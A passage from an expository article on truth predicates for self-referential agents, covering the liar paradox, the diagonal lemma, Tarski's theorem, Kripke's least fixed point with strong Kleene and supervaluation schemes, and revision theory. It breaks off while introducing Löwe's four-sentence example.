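# Truth Predicates for Self-Referential Agents: Revision Theory, Kripke's Least Fixed Point and Probabilistic Self-Reference

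## Why can an agent's word for truth not work like an ordinary predicate?

A truth predicate is an expression, such as "is true", that a speaker applies to sentences. An ordinary predicate like "is short" divides sentences into the short ones and the rest. The liar paradox shows that "is true" can't divide them in quite the same way. The paradox comes from a sentence that says of itself that it is not true. If it is true, then things are as it says, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it says, so it is true. *Self-Reference and Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) notes that the paradox is usually attributed to Eubulides the Megarian, in the fourth century BC.

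The paradox bears on any agent that makes judgements about its own judgements. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, the logician Saul Kripke (1975) imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who doesn't yet have it. The learner is told to assert that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself, and to deny that it is true exactly when they may deny the sentence. For a learner who follows this rule, "true" becomes a self-predicate, a predicate by which an agent describes its own sentences or judgements. It applies to the sentences that the agent may assert or believe, and this doesn't guarantee that those sentences are in fact the true ones. Another self-predicate is "has probability at least r for me", where the probability is the agent's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

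Three theories describe how self-predicates might behave. Kripke leaves "true" undefined for some sentences and looks for the smallest interpretation that agrees with its own results. The revision theory, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out at length in 1993, treats truth as a circularly defined concept and examines what happens when a reasoner keeps revising a guess about which sentences are true. Paul Christiano and others work with probabilities instead, and require only that an agent know its own probabilities approximately. All three theories respond to a negative result that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s.

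### How a sentence comes to be about itself

To say anything about a sentence, a speaker needs a name for it. Putting the sentence in quotation marks makes one, but a sentence can't contain its own quotation, because the quotation is always longer than the sentence.

The simplest way to make a sentence refer to itself is to give it a proper name. If "Jack" names the sentence "Jack is short", then that sentence is about its own length. Kripke argues that this isn't circular, because the name refers to a string of marks, which can be named before anyone interprets it.

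Self-reference can also arise by accident. In another of Kripke's examples, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Usually both remarks are harmless. But suppose that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. Then each remark is true if and only if it is false, and neither man has to know this. Kripke concludes that we cannot filter out paradoxical sentences in advance by inspecting their form or meaning, because whether they are paradoxical depends on the facts.

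Arithmetic offers a third route, which needs neither new names nor unlucky facts. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula by a mechanical scheme, so that the numeral for a formula's number can serve as the formula's name. Write ⌜D⌝ for the numeral that names D in this way. The diagonal lemma then holds for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic: for every formula F(x) with one free variable x, there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

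D ↔ F(⌜D⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". In other words, D is equivalent to the claim that D has the property F. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses a single operation, substitution, several times over.

1. Let sub(m, n) be the number of the formula that results from putting the numeral for n in place of x in formula number m. The operation is purely mechanical, and the language of arithmetic can express it.
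2. Given F(x), form a new formula G(x), which says that the number sub(x, x) has the property F.
3. G(x) has a number too. Call it k, and put the numeral for k in place of x. The result is the sentence G(k), which says that sub(k, k) has the property F. This sentence is D.
4. Now work out sub(k, k). It is the number of the formula that results from putting k into formula number k. Formula number k is G(x), so the result is G(k), which is D. The theory can check this calculation, and so it proves that D holds if and only if D's number has the property F.

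The lecture notes *Self-reference Theorem* give an English version from the philosopher W. V. Quine. His sentence consists of the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation", written first inside quotation marks and then again without them. The sentence is about the result of appending that phrase to its own quotation, and that result is the sentence itself.

As Heck observes in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic*, a sentence like D refers to itself through a description that it alone happens to fit, rather than by name. Kripke (2020) shows in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference* how to let sentences name themselves. For each formula Fᵢ(x), he adds a new constant aᵢ and an axiom that aᵢ equals the number of the formula Fᵢ(aᵢ). The constants are only new names for particular numbers, so replacing each with its numeral turns every proof in the larger system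 into a proof in the old one. The additions therefore prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, and neither kind of self-reference introduces an inconsistency into arithmetic.

Four test cases will do most of the work in comparing the theories:

- the liar, λ: "λ is not true";
- the truth-teller, τ: "τ is true";
- the three-sentence loop, in which A says "B is true or C is true", B says "A is true", and C says "A is not true";
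- the threshold sentence, π with index r: "my probability for this sentence is below r".

### Tarski's theorem

The T-biconditional for a sentence S is the statement that S is true if and only if things are as S describes them. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski held that an adequate definition of truth must imply every statement of this form, which seems like a minimal requirement.

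Logicians call the fixed interpretation of all the vocabulary other than "true" the ground model. The extension of a classical predicate is a set, and each sentence is either in the set or out of it. So if "true" is a classical predicate, we need a set of sentences to serve as its extension. The course handout *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* states that this set must be identical to the set of sentences that come out true when it is the extension of "true".

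With the liar in the language, no set meets the requirement. Write T for the truth predicate and ¬ for "not". The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "x is not true", provides a sentence λ for which the theory proves

λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝.

The T-biconditional for the same sentence is

λ ↔ T⌜λ⌝.

Together they give T⌜λ⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, a contradiction. Hence any theory that contains basic arithmetic and all the T-biconditionals is inconsistent, which is Tarski's theorem. In terms of sets, if the extension of "true" contains λ, then λ is false and should not be in it, and if the extension does not contain λ, then λ is true and should be in it.

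Replacing "true" with a more modest word, such as "knowable", doesn't help an agent much, as Richard Montague showed in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his result with four assumptions: whatever is knowable is so; that principle is itself knowable; the theorems of arithmetic are knowable; and whatever follows from knowable things is knowable. Let κ be a sentence that says "κ is not knowable". If κ were knowable, it would be so, and therefore not knowable. So κ is not knowable, which is what κ says, and we have proved κ. The proof relies only on knowable things, so κ is also knowable, and the theory is inconsistent. Any predicate that satisfies all the T-biconditionals also satisfies Montague's four assumptions, so his theorem is stronger than the one that rules out such a predicate.

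Tarski thought that any language with classical logic, its own truth predicate and the means to refer to its own sentences would be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) calls this "not quite right", a point that goes back to Gupta. Suppose a language has no arithmetic, its only predicate is "true", and it has a quotation name for each of its sentences. If we add three names that set up the three-sentence loop, exactly one classical extension for "true" satisfies every T-biconditional. If we instead add a name that sets up the truth-teller, exactly two do, and if we add one that sets up the liar, none do. So self-reference alone doesn't rule out a classical truth predicate. The language must also be able to form a sentence that behaves like the liar, and once arithmetic is available, the diagonal lemma guarantees that it can. An agent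 that can do elementary arithmetic and number its own sentences is therefore in the position Tarski described.

### Could the agent do without such sentences?

Tarski's own solution was a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no truth predicate. The next has a predicate "true₁" for sentences of the bottom language, the one above that has "true₂" for sentences of the lower two, and so on. Nobody can then form the liar sentence, because each truth predicate applies only to sentences of lower languages.

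A hierarchy of truth words has serious drawbacks. In Kripke's example, Dean asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, while Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's remark, but in the hierarchy at most one of them can succeed, since each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet ordinary listeners can often tell who is right. If Dean has made one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false, and if everything else Nixon said about it was false too, Dean's claim is true. An agent using the hierarchy would lose these easy verdicts along with the paradoxes, and it would need a new word for truth every time it reflected on its previous reflections.

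Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, considers a more technical way to avoid the problem for credence. One can treat "the probability is at least r that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, instead of as a predicate, which attaches to a sentence's name. The diagonal lemma then can't be used to construct a sentence about its own probability. But an operator language has no easy way to generalise over sentences, so it can't express an ordinary remark like "Chris has some degrees of belief strictly between 0 and 1". A predicate makes this easy to express, but it also allows the threshold sentences.

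Facts about the world can also create a threshold sentence, even if the grammar doesn't. Campbell-Moore adapts a case from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her boss is so insecure that he will promote only someone who seems to lack confidence. Alice is very bad at pretending, so she seems to lack confidence only if she does. She therefore gets the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. "Alice will get the promotion" is thus related to Alice's credence in the same way as the threshold sentence with index 1/2.

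The story is possible, since some bosses are insecure and some people are bad at hiding how confident they are. If Alice doesn't know how her boss thinks, she has no special difficulty, because her credence just happens to affect the outcome. The puzzle arises when she knows about the arrangement and can see that she would get the promotion with a credence of 0.2 but not with a credence of 0.8. Andy Egan and Adam Elga have argued that a rational agent in her place should not believe that the arrangement holds. Campbell-Moore replies that this answer doesn't extend to the threshold sentence from the diagonal lemma, because there the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic.

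The case also has a counterpart in which beliefs make themselves true, which Campbell-Moore adapts from Jennifer Carr. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt could stop you from doing a handstand, and that you will succeed if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. Confidence then leads to success and doubt to failure, so either belief is borne out, much as the truth-teller can consistently be either true or false.

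### Stages beyond the finite

Kripke's theory and the revision theory both work out the extension of "true" in stages, and the finite stages are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revision gives an example. Let S₀ be a logical truth, let S₁ say that S₀ is true, let S₂ say that S₁ is true, and so on, and let U say that all the sentences in this infinite series are true. A reasoner counts none of these sentences as true at stage 0, and at each later stage counts as true whatever the previous stage's verdicts make true. S₀ is first counted as true at stage 1, S₁ at stage 2 and S₂ at stage 3. Every sentence in the series is eventually counted as true, but at each finite stage infinitely many are not yet, so U is not counted as true at any finite stage, although it is plainly true. The reasoner needs a stage that comes after all the finite ones, and the ordinal numbers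 provide it. They begin 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, continue with a number ω that is greater than all of these, then ω+1, ω+2 and, after infinitely many more, ω×2, and they never end. A successor stage, such as 3 or ω+1, comes immediately after another stage, and the reasoner calculates its verdicts from that one. A limit stage, such as ω or ω×2, has infinitely many stages before it but none immediately before it, so it needs its own rule for combining the earlier verdicts. Here the rule can keep the verdicts that have stopped changing. Every sentence in the series then counts as true at stage ω, and U counts as true at stage ω+1.

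We then need to ask the same questions of each of the three theories. For which sentences about its own judgements does the agent reach a fixed verdict or a definite probability? Is every sentence the agent settles on as true really true? Can the agent work out its settled judgements, endorse them in its own language, and rely on them when deciding what to believe and do?

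## What does an agent judge true at Kripke's least fixed point?

Tarski's theorem concerns a truth predicate that sorts every sentence into one of two groups. Kripke drops that requirement and interprets "true" with two sets that don't overlap. The extension, E, contains the sentences to which "true" definitely applies, and the anti-extension, A, contains those to which it definitely doesn't, along with everything that isn't a sentence. If a sentence is in neither set, the claim that it is true is undefined.

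Kripke adopts the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that a sentence is an attempt to make a statement, and that the attempt can fail even though the sentence is meaningful. "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" has a clear meaning, but whether a speaker makes a statement with it depends on what Nixon said. Kripke also insists that "undefined" is not an extra truth value, just as it is not an extra number when a mathematical function has no value for some input.

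### Strong Kleene evaluation

If "true" is only partly defined, some sentences containing it will be undefined too, and the agent needs rules for evaluating sentences built from them. Kripke mainly uses the strong Kleene scheme, which Stephen Kleene set out in 1952. "Not P" is true if P is false, false if P is true, and undefined if P is undefined. The rules for "or" and "and" follow, and the order of P and Q doesn't matter.

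| P | Q | P or Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| true | undefined | true | undefined |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | undefined | undefined | false |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

A compound sentence has a truth value whenever the values of its parts determine one. "Snow is white or λ" is true because one true half is enough. If λ is undefined, "λ or not λ" is undefined too, because neither half has a value. "If P then Q" is short for "not P, or Q", so "if λ then λ" is also undefined in that case. "Something is F" is true if F is true of at least one thing, false if F is false of everything, and otherwise undefined. "Everything is F" is true if F is true of everything, false if F is false of at least one thing, and otherwise undefined.

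With these rules, an agent can often decide a claim about truth from partial information. Kripke's example is "Some sentence printed in the New York Daily News, October 7, 1971, is true". If "Snow is white" appeared in that issue, an agent that already calls that sentence true can assert the claim about the newspaper, even if the same page also contained a liar sentence.

### The jump and its least fixed point

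Given any partial interpretation (E, A) of "true", the agent can use the Kleene rules to evaluate every sentence of its language, including sentences about truth. Let E′ be the set of sentences that come out true, and let A′ contain the sentences that come out false, plus the non-sentences. The operation that leads from the old pair to the new one is the Kripke jump, J:

J(E, A) = (E′, A′).

A fixed point is a pair that the jump leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, a sentence S and the claim that S is true are both true, both false or both undefined. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* points out that this doesn't make every T-biconditional true. If λ is undefined, so is "λ is true if and only if λ", since neither side has a value. Tarski's proof needs that biconditional as a premise to derive a contradiction, so the contradiction doesn't arise here.

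To find a fixed point, Kripke starts with an agent that has not yet judged any sentence true or false and applies the jump J repeatedly. At stage 0 the extension and anti-extension are both empty. Each successor stage is J applied to the stage before it. At a limit stage, the new extension is the union of all the earlier extensions, and likewise for the anti-extension.

The construction works because the jump J is monotone. One interpretation (E*, A*) extends another (E, A) if E* includes E and A* includes A, and monotonicity means that J(E*, A*) then extends J(E, A). When the agent extends its interpretation of "true", undefined sentences may gain a value, but no sentence loses or changes the value it has. We can check this by working up from simple sentences. "S is true" has a value only if S is in E or A, and S remains there when the sets grow. The Kleene rules then give a compound its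 value because of values that its parts have, never because a part lacks one. A connective that made a compound true whenever its part was false or undefined would break monotonicity, since the compound would switch from true to false if an undefined part later became true. Kripke's language can't contain such a connective, and Gupta and Belnap criticize his theory for this restriction.

Monotonicity leads to a least fixed point in four steps.

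1. The stages only grow. Stage 1 extends stage 0, because stage 0 is empty. If one stage extends its predecessor, applying the jump to both shows that the next stage extends that one in turn. At limit stages nothing is discarded.
2. The growth must stop. A language has a fixed set of sentences, and if every stage settled a new one, they would run out. As *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) puts the point, there are more ordinals than sentences.
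3. A stage that equals its successor is a fixed point, by definition.
4. Every other fixed point extends this one. Any fixed point F extends the empty stage 0. If F extends a given stage, then J(F) extends the next stage, and J(F) is just F. At a limit stage, F includes everything in the earlier stages and so includes their union.

E and A must also stay disjoint, and they do, because the Kleene rules never make a sentence both true and false when the extension and anti-extension of "true" are disjoint. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* notes that monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for fixed points to exist.

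Since a sentence is false exactly when its negation is true, we can keep track of the extension alone. Let Φ(X) be the set of sentences that the Kleene rules make true when X is the extension and the anti-extension contains the sentences whose negations are in X. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) then gives the whole construction as

I₀ = Φ(∅), I_β = Φ(⋃_{α<β} I_α),

where ∅ is the empty set and ⋃ takes the union of all earlier stages. This numbering counts the result of the first jump as stage 0, whereas Kripke starts from the empty interpretation.

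*The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* reaches the same fixed point without ordinals. Its proof lists twelve conditions on a set of sentences. For example, the set must contain every true equation, "S is true" if it contains S, and "P and Q" if it contains both P and Q. The set of all sentences meets all twelve conditions. The set of sentences common to all such sets also meets them, and it is the extension of "true" at the least fixed point. Each sentence in this smallest set is there because of exactly one condition, and the sentence's grammatical form shows which one.

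### A chain of truth claims, stage by stage

This example uses the earlier series of truth claims S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, together with U, but S₀ is now "Snow is white". It also adds a sentence N, "S₀ is not true". The table shows which sentences are in the extension of "true" at each stage (marked "true"), which are in the anti-extension ("false"), and which are in neither (a dash).

| Sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ω | ω+1 | ω+2 |
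|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀: snow is white | – | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| S₁: S₀ is true | – | – | true | true | true | true | true |
| S₂: S₁ is true | – | – | – | true | true | true | true |
| N: S₀ is not true | – | – | false | false | false | false | false |
| U: every sentence in the series is true | – | – | – | – | – | true | true |
| "U is true" | – | – | – | – | – | – | true |
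| λ: λ is not true | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The agent can see that snow is white without understanding "true", so S₀ enters the extension at stage 1. The agent can then evaluate S₁ as true and N as false, and both verdicts appear at stage 2. U again enters the extension only at stage ω+1. Before then no member of the series is false, so U is undefined rather than false, and the agent never has to withdraw a denial of it.

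In a Tarskian hierarchy, asserting U requires a truth predicate above all the finite levels. Kripke observed in 1975 that the existing literature had defined the hierarchy only for finite levels. His own construction only requires taking a union of sets at a limit.

The liar sentence λ never enters the extension or the anti-extension. If it did, there would be a first stage at which it appeared. This couldn't be a limit stage, because limit stages only collect sentences from earlier ones. So it would be a successor stage, and λ would have had a truth value when the agent evaluated it using the previous stage's sets. But λ is "λ is not true", which has a truth value only if λ is already in one of those sets. So λ would have appeared earlier, which contradicts this being the first stage. The same argument shows that the truth-teller never enters either set. The agent never counts the liar as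 true, but it can't report this by asserting "λ is not true", because that sentence is the liar.

### Grounded sentences

A sentence is grounded if it has a truth value at the least fixed point. Kripke's definition makes exact an idea that philosophers had already used informally. To find out whether a sentence about truth is true, we look at the sentences it is about, then at any sentences those are about, and so on. If we eventually reach sentences that don't mention truth and these settle the matter, the original sentence is grounded.

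He also assigns each grounded sentence a level, the first stage from which the agent can evaluate it as true or false. "Snow is white" has level 0, S₁ has level 1 and U has level ω. Each enters the extension one stage later.

The level of a sentence often depends on facts that the speaker doesn't know. If "Every sentence on the blackboard is untrue" is the only sentence on the blackboard, it is a liar sentence and has no level. If the blackboard instead has three false sentences, with levels 2, 4 and 13, the claim is true and has level 14. The speaker uses the same word "true" in both cases and doesn't have to choose a level in advance.

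The agent also reaches the verdicts about Dean and Nixon that were unavailable in Tarski's hierarchy. Suppose Dean's one other true statement about Watergate has level 3. Then Nixon's claim about Dean is false, with level 4. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim about Nixon is true, with a level of at least 5.

The agent can also define Tarski's separate truth predicates. "True₁" applies to true sentences that don't contain the word "true", "true₂" applies to true sentences whose only word for truth is "true₁", and so on. Kripke shows that at the least fixed point, each of these predicates is either true or false of any given sentence. The agent can therefore draw every distinction that the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy allow.

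### What "least" adds

The least fixed point is usually one of many. Suppose the agent starts by putting the truth-teller τ in the extension and leaving everything else undecided. From this interpretation τ evaluates as true, so the jump keeps it in the extension, and the stages grow as before until they reach a fixed point where τ is true. If the agent starts with τ in the anti-extension, it reaches a fixed point where τ is false. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* states the general condition that if each starting verdict is one the jump would return, there is a smallest fixed point containing them all. Heikkilä (2018), in *A mathematical theory of truth and an application to the regress problem*, proves a similar result for a more restricted language. Arithmetic supplies infinitely many different truth-tellers, and a fixed point can make any selection of them true, any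 selection of the others false, and leave the rest undefined.

Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value at any fixed point. The liar is paradoxical, since a fixed point that put it in either set would have to put it in both. The truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical. An agent could treat it as true or as false and still follow the rule that calling a sentence true goes with asserting it, but nothing in the ground model favours either choice.

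The agent makes no such choices at the least fixed point. Every other fixed point extends it, so a grounded sentence has the same value at all of them. An agent that accepts only the values assigned at the least fixed point will never contradict another agent that uses "true" consistently and agrees about the non-semantic facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revision reports the complaint that, if all fixed points are equally acceptable, the facts and the meanings of other words don't determine what is true. Using the least fixed point avoids this problem because each ground model has only one.

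The least fixed point leaves undefined some ungrounded sentences that could have a value without any arbitrary choice. Let μ be the sentence "Either μ or its negation is true". If μ were false, its negation would be true, which would make μ true. So no fixed point makes μ false, and some make it true. At the least fixed point μ is still undefined, because the agent could give μ a value only if it had already given it one.

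Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if it doesn't conflict with any other fixed point about a sentence's truth value. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which he describes as the largest interpretation of "true" that makes no arbitrary assignments, and μ is true there. There is no largest fixed point overall, because no fixed point can contain both one where τ is true and one where τ is false. Kripke thinks the least fixed point is probably the most natural model of the intuitive concept of truth, but he makes no firm recommendation. The least fixed point is the better choice for an agent that wants every verdict to rest on facts outside its own judgements, because μ is supported only by itself at the largest intrinsic one.

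### Recovering classical logic with supervaluations

The strong Kleene scheme leaves some innocent sentences undefined. Let V be "Every sentence is true or not true". For V to be true, each instance must be true, including "V is true or V is not true". That instance has a value only if V is already in the extension or the anti-extension, so V can't first enter either set at any stage. The same reasoning applies to "Every true sentence is true". V is undefined at the least fixed point even in a language with no liar or truth-teller. Gupta and Belnap count this as a serious fault.

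Kripke suggests an alternative based on Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation. A classical completion of (E, A) is a set of sentences X that could serve as a classical extension for "true" and agrees with the verdicts reached so far: it includes everything in E and nothing in A. Sentences in neither E nor A may be in X or out of it. The agent counts a sentence as true if ordinary classical logic makes it true on every admissible completion, as false if it is false on every admissible completion, and otherwise as undefined. The schemes differ in which completions they admit:

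- all completions;
- consistent completions, which never contain both a sentence and its negation;
- maximally consistent completions, which contain exactly one of each sentence and its negation.

*Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (Dopico and Hayashi, 2024) discusses a variant that drops the agreement with A and requires X only to include E. The set of all sentences is then one of the completions, and it counts every sentence as true, so no fixed point of this variant classifies "'0 = 1' is not true" as true.

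The supervaluation jump is also monotone. As E and A grow, fewer completions agree with them, so a sentence true on all the old completions is true on all the remaining ones. So Kripke's argument for a least fixed point still applies, and the verdicts at that point are as follows.

| Sentence | Strong Kleene | All completions | Consistent | Maximally consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
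| λ or not λ | undefined | true | true | true |
| Every sentence is true or not true | undefined | true | true | true |
| No sentence is true together with its negation | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| For every sentence, it or its negation is true | undefined | undefined | undefined | true |

If the agent admits all completions, it recovers every law of classical logic. It can also assert in its own language that everything provable in classical logic is true. Restricting the completions adds laws about truth itself. Some completions contain both λ and its negation, and the agent must exclude these to rule out a true contradiction. Others contain neither, and only the maximally consistent scheme excludes those.

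In exchange, the agent gives up the rule that the values of a compound's parts determine the value of the whole. "λ or not λ" is true because each completion makes one half true, though neither half is true on all of them. "λ or λ" is undefined, even though it too is a disjunction of two undefined sentences. General claims are affected in the same way. On the maximally consistent scheme, the agent can assert "Either λ or its negation is true", but it can never assert of either one that it is true. Kripke warns that the last sentence in the table therefore needs careful interpretation, because it is true at a fixed point that contains neither λ nor its negation.

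Restrictions on completions can't be arbitrarily strong. If no completion is admissible, every sentence is vacuously true on all admissible completions, and the agent asserts everything. This would happen if the agent admitted only completions that satisfy all the T-biconditionals, because by Tarski's theorem there are none in a language with arithmetic. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (Dopico, Nicolai and Stern, 2025) states a condition that prevents this collapse. Roughly, if every finite set of the consistent interpretations under consideration shares an admissible completion, then all of them together must share one. The three schemes listed above satisfy this condition.

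Johannes Stern had earlier proposed a compromise, partly to reduce the complexity of supervaluations. A sentence counts as true if it follows, by ordinary logic and arithmetic, from something that the strong Kleene rules make true. "λ or not λ" then counts as true because it is a theorem of logic. But Dopico and colleagues found that, unlike the strong Kleene fixed points, every consistent fixed point of this scheme has some property F for which "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on are all true but "Every number is F" isn't. An ordinary proof can use only finitely many premises, so it can't derive the generalisation from its infinitely many instances.

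Supervaluations help with Gupta and Belnap's complaint about languages without vicious self-reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kremer showed in 2010 that, on a natural variant of the supervaluation scheme, "true" has an ordinary classical extension at the least fixed point whenever the ground model contains no vicious reference. Supervaluations suit an agent that needs to use classical logic throughout, but the agent must then accept some disjunctions without being able to point to a true disjunct. Strong Kleene rules suit an agent that needs to support every true disjunction that way.

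### A predicate for belief or knowledge

Kripke also sketches how to extend the construction to other self-predicates. Given a set of possible worlds and an operator such as "the agent knows that", the agent builds up the interpretation of "true" at all the worlds together, stage by stage. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* describes a jump of this kind, which acts on functions instead of single sets of sentences. Once the agent has interpreted "true", it can define a sentence as known if putting "the agent knows that" in front of it produces a true sentence.

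This predicate makes it possible to generalise, which an operator alone does not, and it avoids Montague's contradiction. The sentence "The agent doesn't know this sentence" has a value at a given stage only if it already had one at an earlier stage, so it remains undefined, as the liar does. Kripke thought that possible-worlds treatments of belief and similar attitudes involve considerable philosophical difficulties, and he offered the construction only to those willing to accept such a treatment.

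## How does revision theory draw stable verdicts from a circular definition?

In revision theory, the agent starts by guessing whether each sentence is true and then corrects its guesses repeatedly, whereas Kripke's agent starts with no verdicts about truth and adds only those it will never have to withdraw. Any verdict may change during revision, but "true" has an ordinary extension at each stage, so the agent can use classical logic throughout. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed this idea independently and published it in 1982. Gupta and Belnap later generalized it into a theory of circular definitions, with truth as one case.

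### A predicate that occurs in its own definition

On the traditional account, a definition must let us replace the new word with words we already understand. Some definitions that look circular pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives an example with a predicate G of numbers. A number is G if it is 0 and at least one of 0 and 1 is G, or if it is 1 and neither of them is G. G appears on both sides of the definition, but only the set {0} satisfies it, so the definition amounts to "x = 0".

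The same entry has another definition from which we can't eliminate G:

Gx =df x is Socrates, or (x is Plato and Gx), or (x is Aristotle and not Gx).

The sign =df marks a definition. Let the domain consist of these three philosophers and Xenocrates. A hypothesis for G is a provisional classical extension, which here is just a set of philosophers. Once the agent adopts a hypothesis h, every word on the right-hand side has an interpretation, and the agent can work out which objects satisfy it. Those objects form the next hypothesis. Write A(x, G) for the right-hand side, M for the ground model, and M + h for the classical model that interprets G as h and everything else as M does. The revision rule δ is then

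δ(h) = the set of objects d such that A(d, G) is true in M + h.

Suppose the agent first guesses that Xenocrates alone is G.

| Object | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | out | in | in | in | in |
| Xenocrates | in | out | out | out | out |
| Aristotle | out | in | out | in | out |
| Plato | out | out | out | out | out |

Socrates enters at stage 1 because he satisfies the definition whatever G is. Xenocrates satisfies no part of it, so he drops out. Aristotle satisfies it exactly when he is not in the current hypothesis, so his status alternates. Plato satisfies it exactly when he is in the current hypothesis, so he stays out here, but he would have stayed in if the agent had included him at the start.

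There are sixteen possible starting hypotheses, and one revision takes each of them into one of two cycles. One cycle alternates between {Socrates} and {Socrates, Aristotle}, and the other alternates between {Socrates, Plato} and {Socrates, Plato, Aristotle}. Whatever the agent guesses first, it ends up including Socrates and excluding Xenocrates, and it can assert both verdicts outright. It reaches no stable verdict on Plato, who behaves like the truth-teller, or on Aristotle, who behaves like the liar.

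In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta calls a hypothesis reflexive if repeated revision eventually leads back to it. A definition is finite if, in every ground model, some fixed number of revisions takes every starting hypothesis to a reflexive one. For these definitions, a sentence is valid in a ground model if it is true on every reflexive hypothesis. A bad first guess such as {Xenocrates}, to which the agent never returns, therefore doesn't affect which sentences are valid. André Chapuis has used finite definitions to construct theories of rational choice in games.

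Finite definitions are also useful for testing rival theories. One example is the predicate that turned out to mean "x = 0". If the agent starts from the empty hypothesis, it moves to {1} and then to {0}, where it stays. Every other start also leads to {0}, so "0 is G" is valid. Supervaluation never reaches this verdict if it starts with G undefined for both numbers. 0 satisfies the definition on completions that contain 0 or 1, but only 1 satisfies it on completions that contain neither. Since neither number satisfies the definition on every completion or fails it on every completion, the jump leaves both undefined. Gupta observes that the least fixed point therefore misses something we can prove from the definition.

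In another of Gupta's examples, a circular definition picks out the natural numbers from the reals, which no non-circular definition in the same first-order language can do. Call a set closed if it contains 0 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Gupta defines G so that revision leaves a closed hypothesis unchanged and replaces any other with the set of all real numbers. The reflexive hypotheses are then exactly the closed sets, and the only numbers that belong to all of them are 0, 1, 2 and so on. However, the agent gets only positive verdicts this way. It can't assert that 1/2 is not G, because 1/2 belongs to some closed sets. Gupta proves that this advantage over non-circular definitions disappears if a finite definition must also rule out every non-member.

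According to the encyclopedia, a meaningful predicate need not divide the world sharply into the things it applies to and the rest, since that requirement would also exclude ordinary words like "bald". No circular definition, not even "Gx =df not Gx", entails anything new outside its own vocabulary, because revision changes only the extension of the defined predicate and leaves the ground model unchanged. By contrast, an axiom stating that each thing is G if and only if it is not G would make the agent's whole theory inconsistent.

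### Truth as a circular concept

To apply the method to truth, Gupta and Belnap treat the T-biconditionals as a definition. Bolander, in *An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference*, combines them into one infinitely long formula:

Tx =df (x = ⌜φ₁⌝ and φ₁) or (x = ⌜φ₂⌝ and φ₂) or (x = ⌜φ₃⌝ and φ₃) or …

Here φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all the sentences of the language. For any one sentence φ, the formula reduces to T⌜φ⌝ =df φ. The definition is circular because some of the sentences contain T. A hypothesis is now a set of sentences that the agent provisionally counts as true, and the revision rule is

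ρ(h) = the set of sentences that are true in M + h.

If ρ(h) = h, then h is a classical extension for "true" that satisfies every T-biconditional. By Tarski's theorem, no such h exists when the language contains the liar. The agent therefore can't expect the whole hypothesis to stop changing, so it looks for individual sentences whose status stops changing.

The next table follows the three-sentence loop and the liar together. The agent starts by counting only B as true.

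| Sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: B is true or C is true | out | in | in | in | in |
| B: A is true | in | out | in | in | in |
| C: A is not true | out | in | out | out | out |
| λ: λ is not true | out | in | out | in | out |

To get stage 1, the agent evaluates each sentence on the assumption that B alone is true. A is true because one of its disjuncts holds. Because A is not in the hypothesis, B is false and C is true. The liar, λ, is also outside the hypothesis, so it is true. To get stage 2, the agent assumes that A, C and λ are true and B is not. A is true again, this time because of C. B is now true, and C and λ are false. From then on A, B and C keep these values, while λ keeps alternating.

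The loop reaches the same verdicts from any start, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revision explains. If the initial hypothesis contains A, B is in at stage 1; otherwise, C is in. Either way, A is in at stage 2, so from stage 3 onwards A and B are in and C is out. This matches ordinary reasoning about the three sentences. At the strong Kleene least fixed point, all three are undefined because none of them can get a value before another has one. Of the supervaluation schemes described earlier, only the maximally consistent one gives the revision verdicts, because C is the negation of B and so every completion it admits contains exactly one of them.

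A sentence may settle even when the sentences it is about do not. Löwe, in *Revision Forever!*, considers four sentences:

1. The second sentence is false.
2. The first sentence is false.
3. Exactly one of the first two sentences is true.
4. Exactly one of the first three sentences is true.

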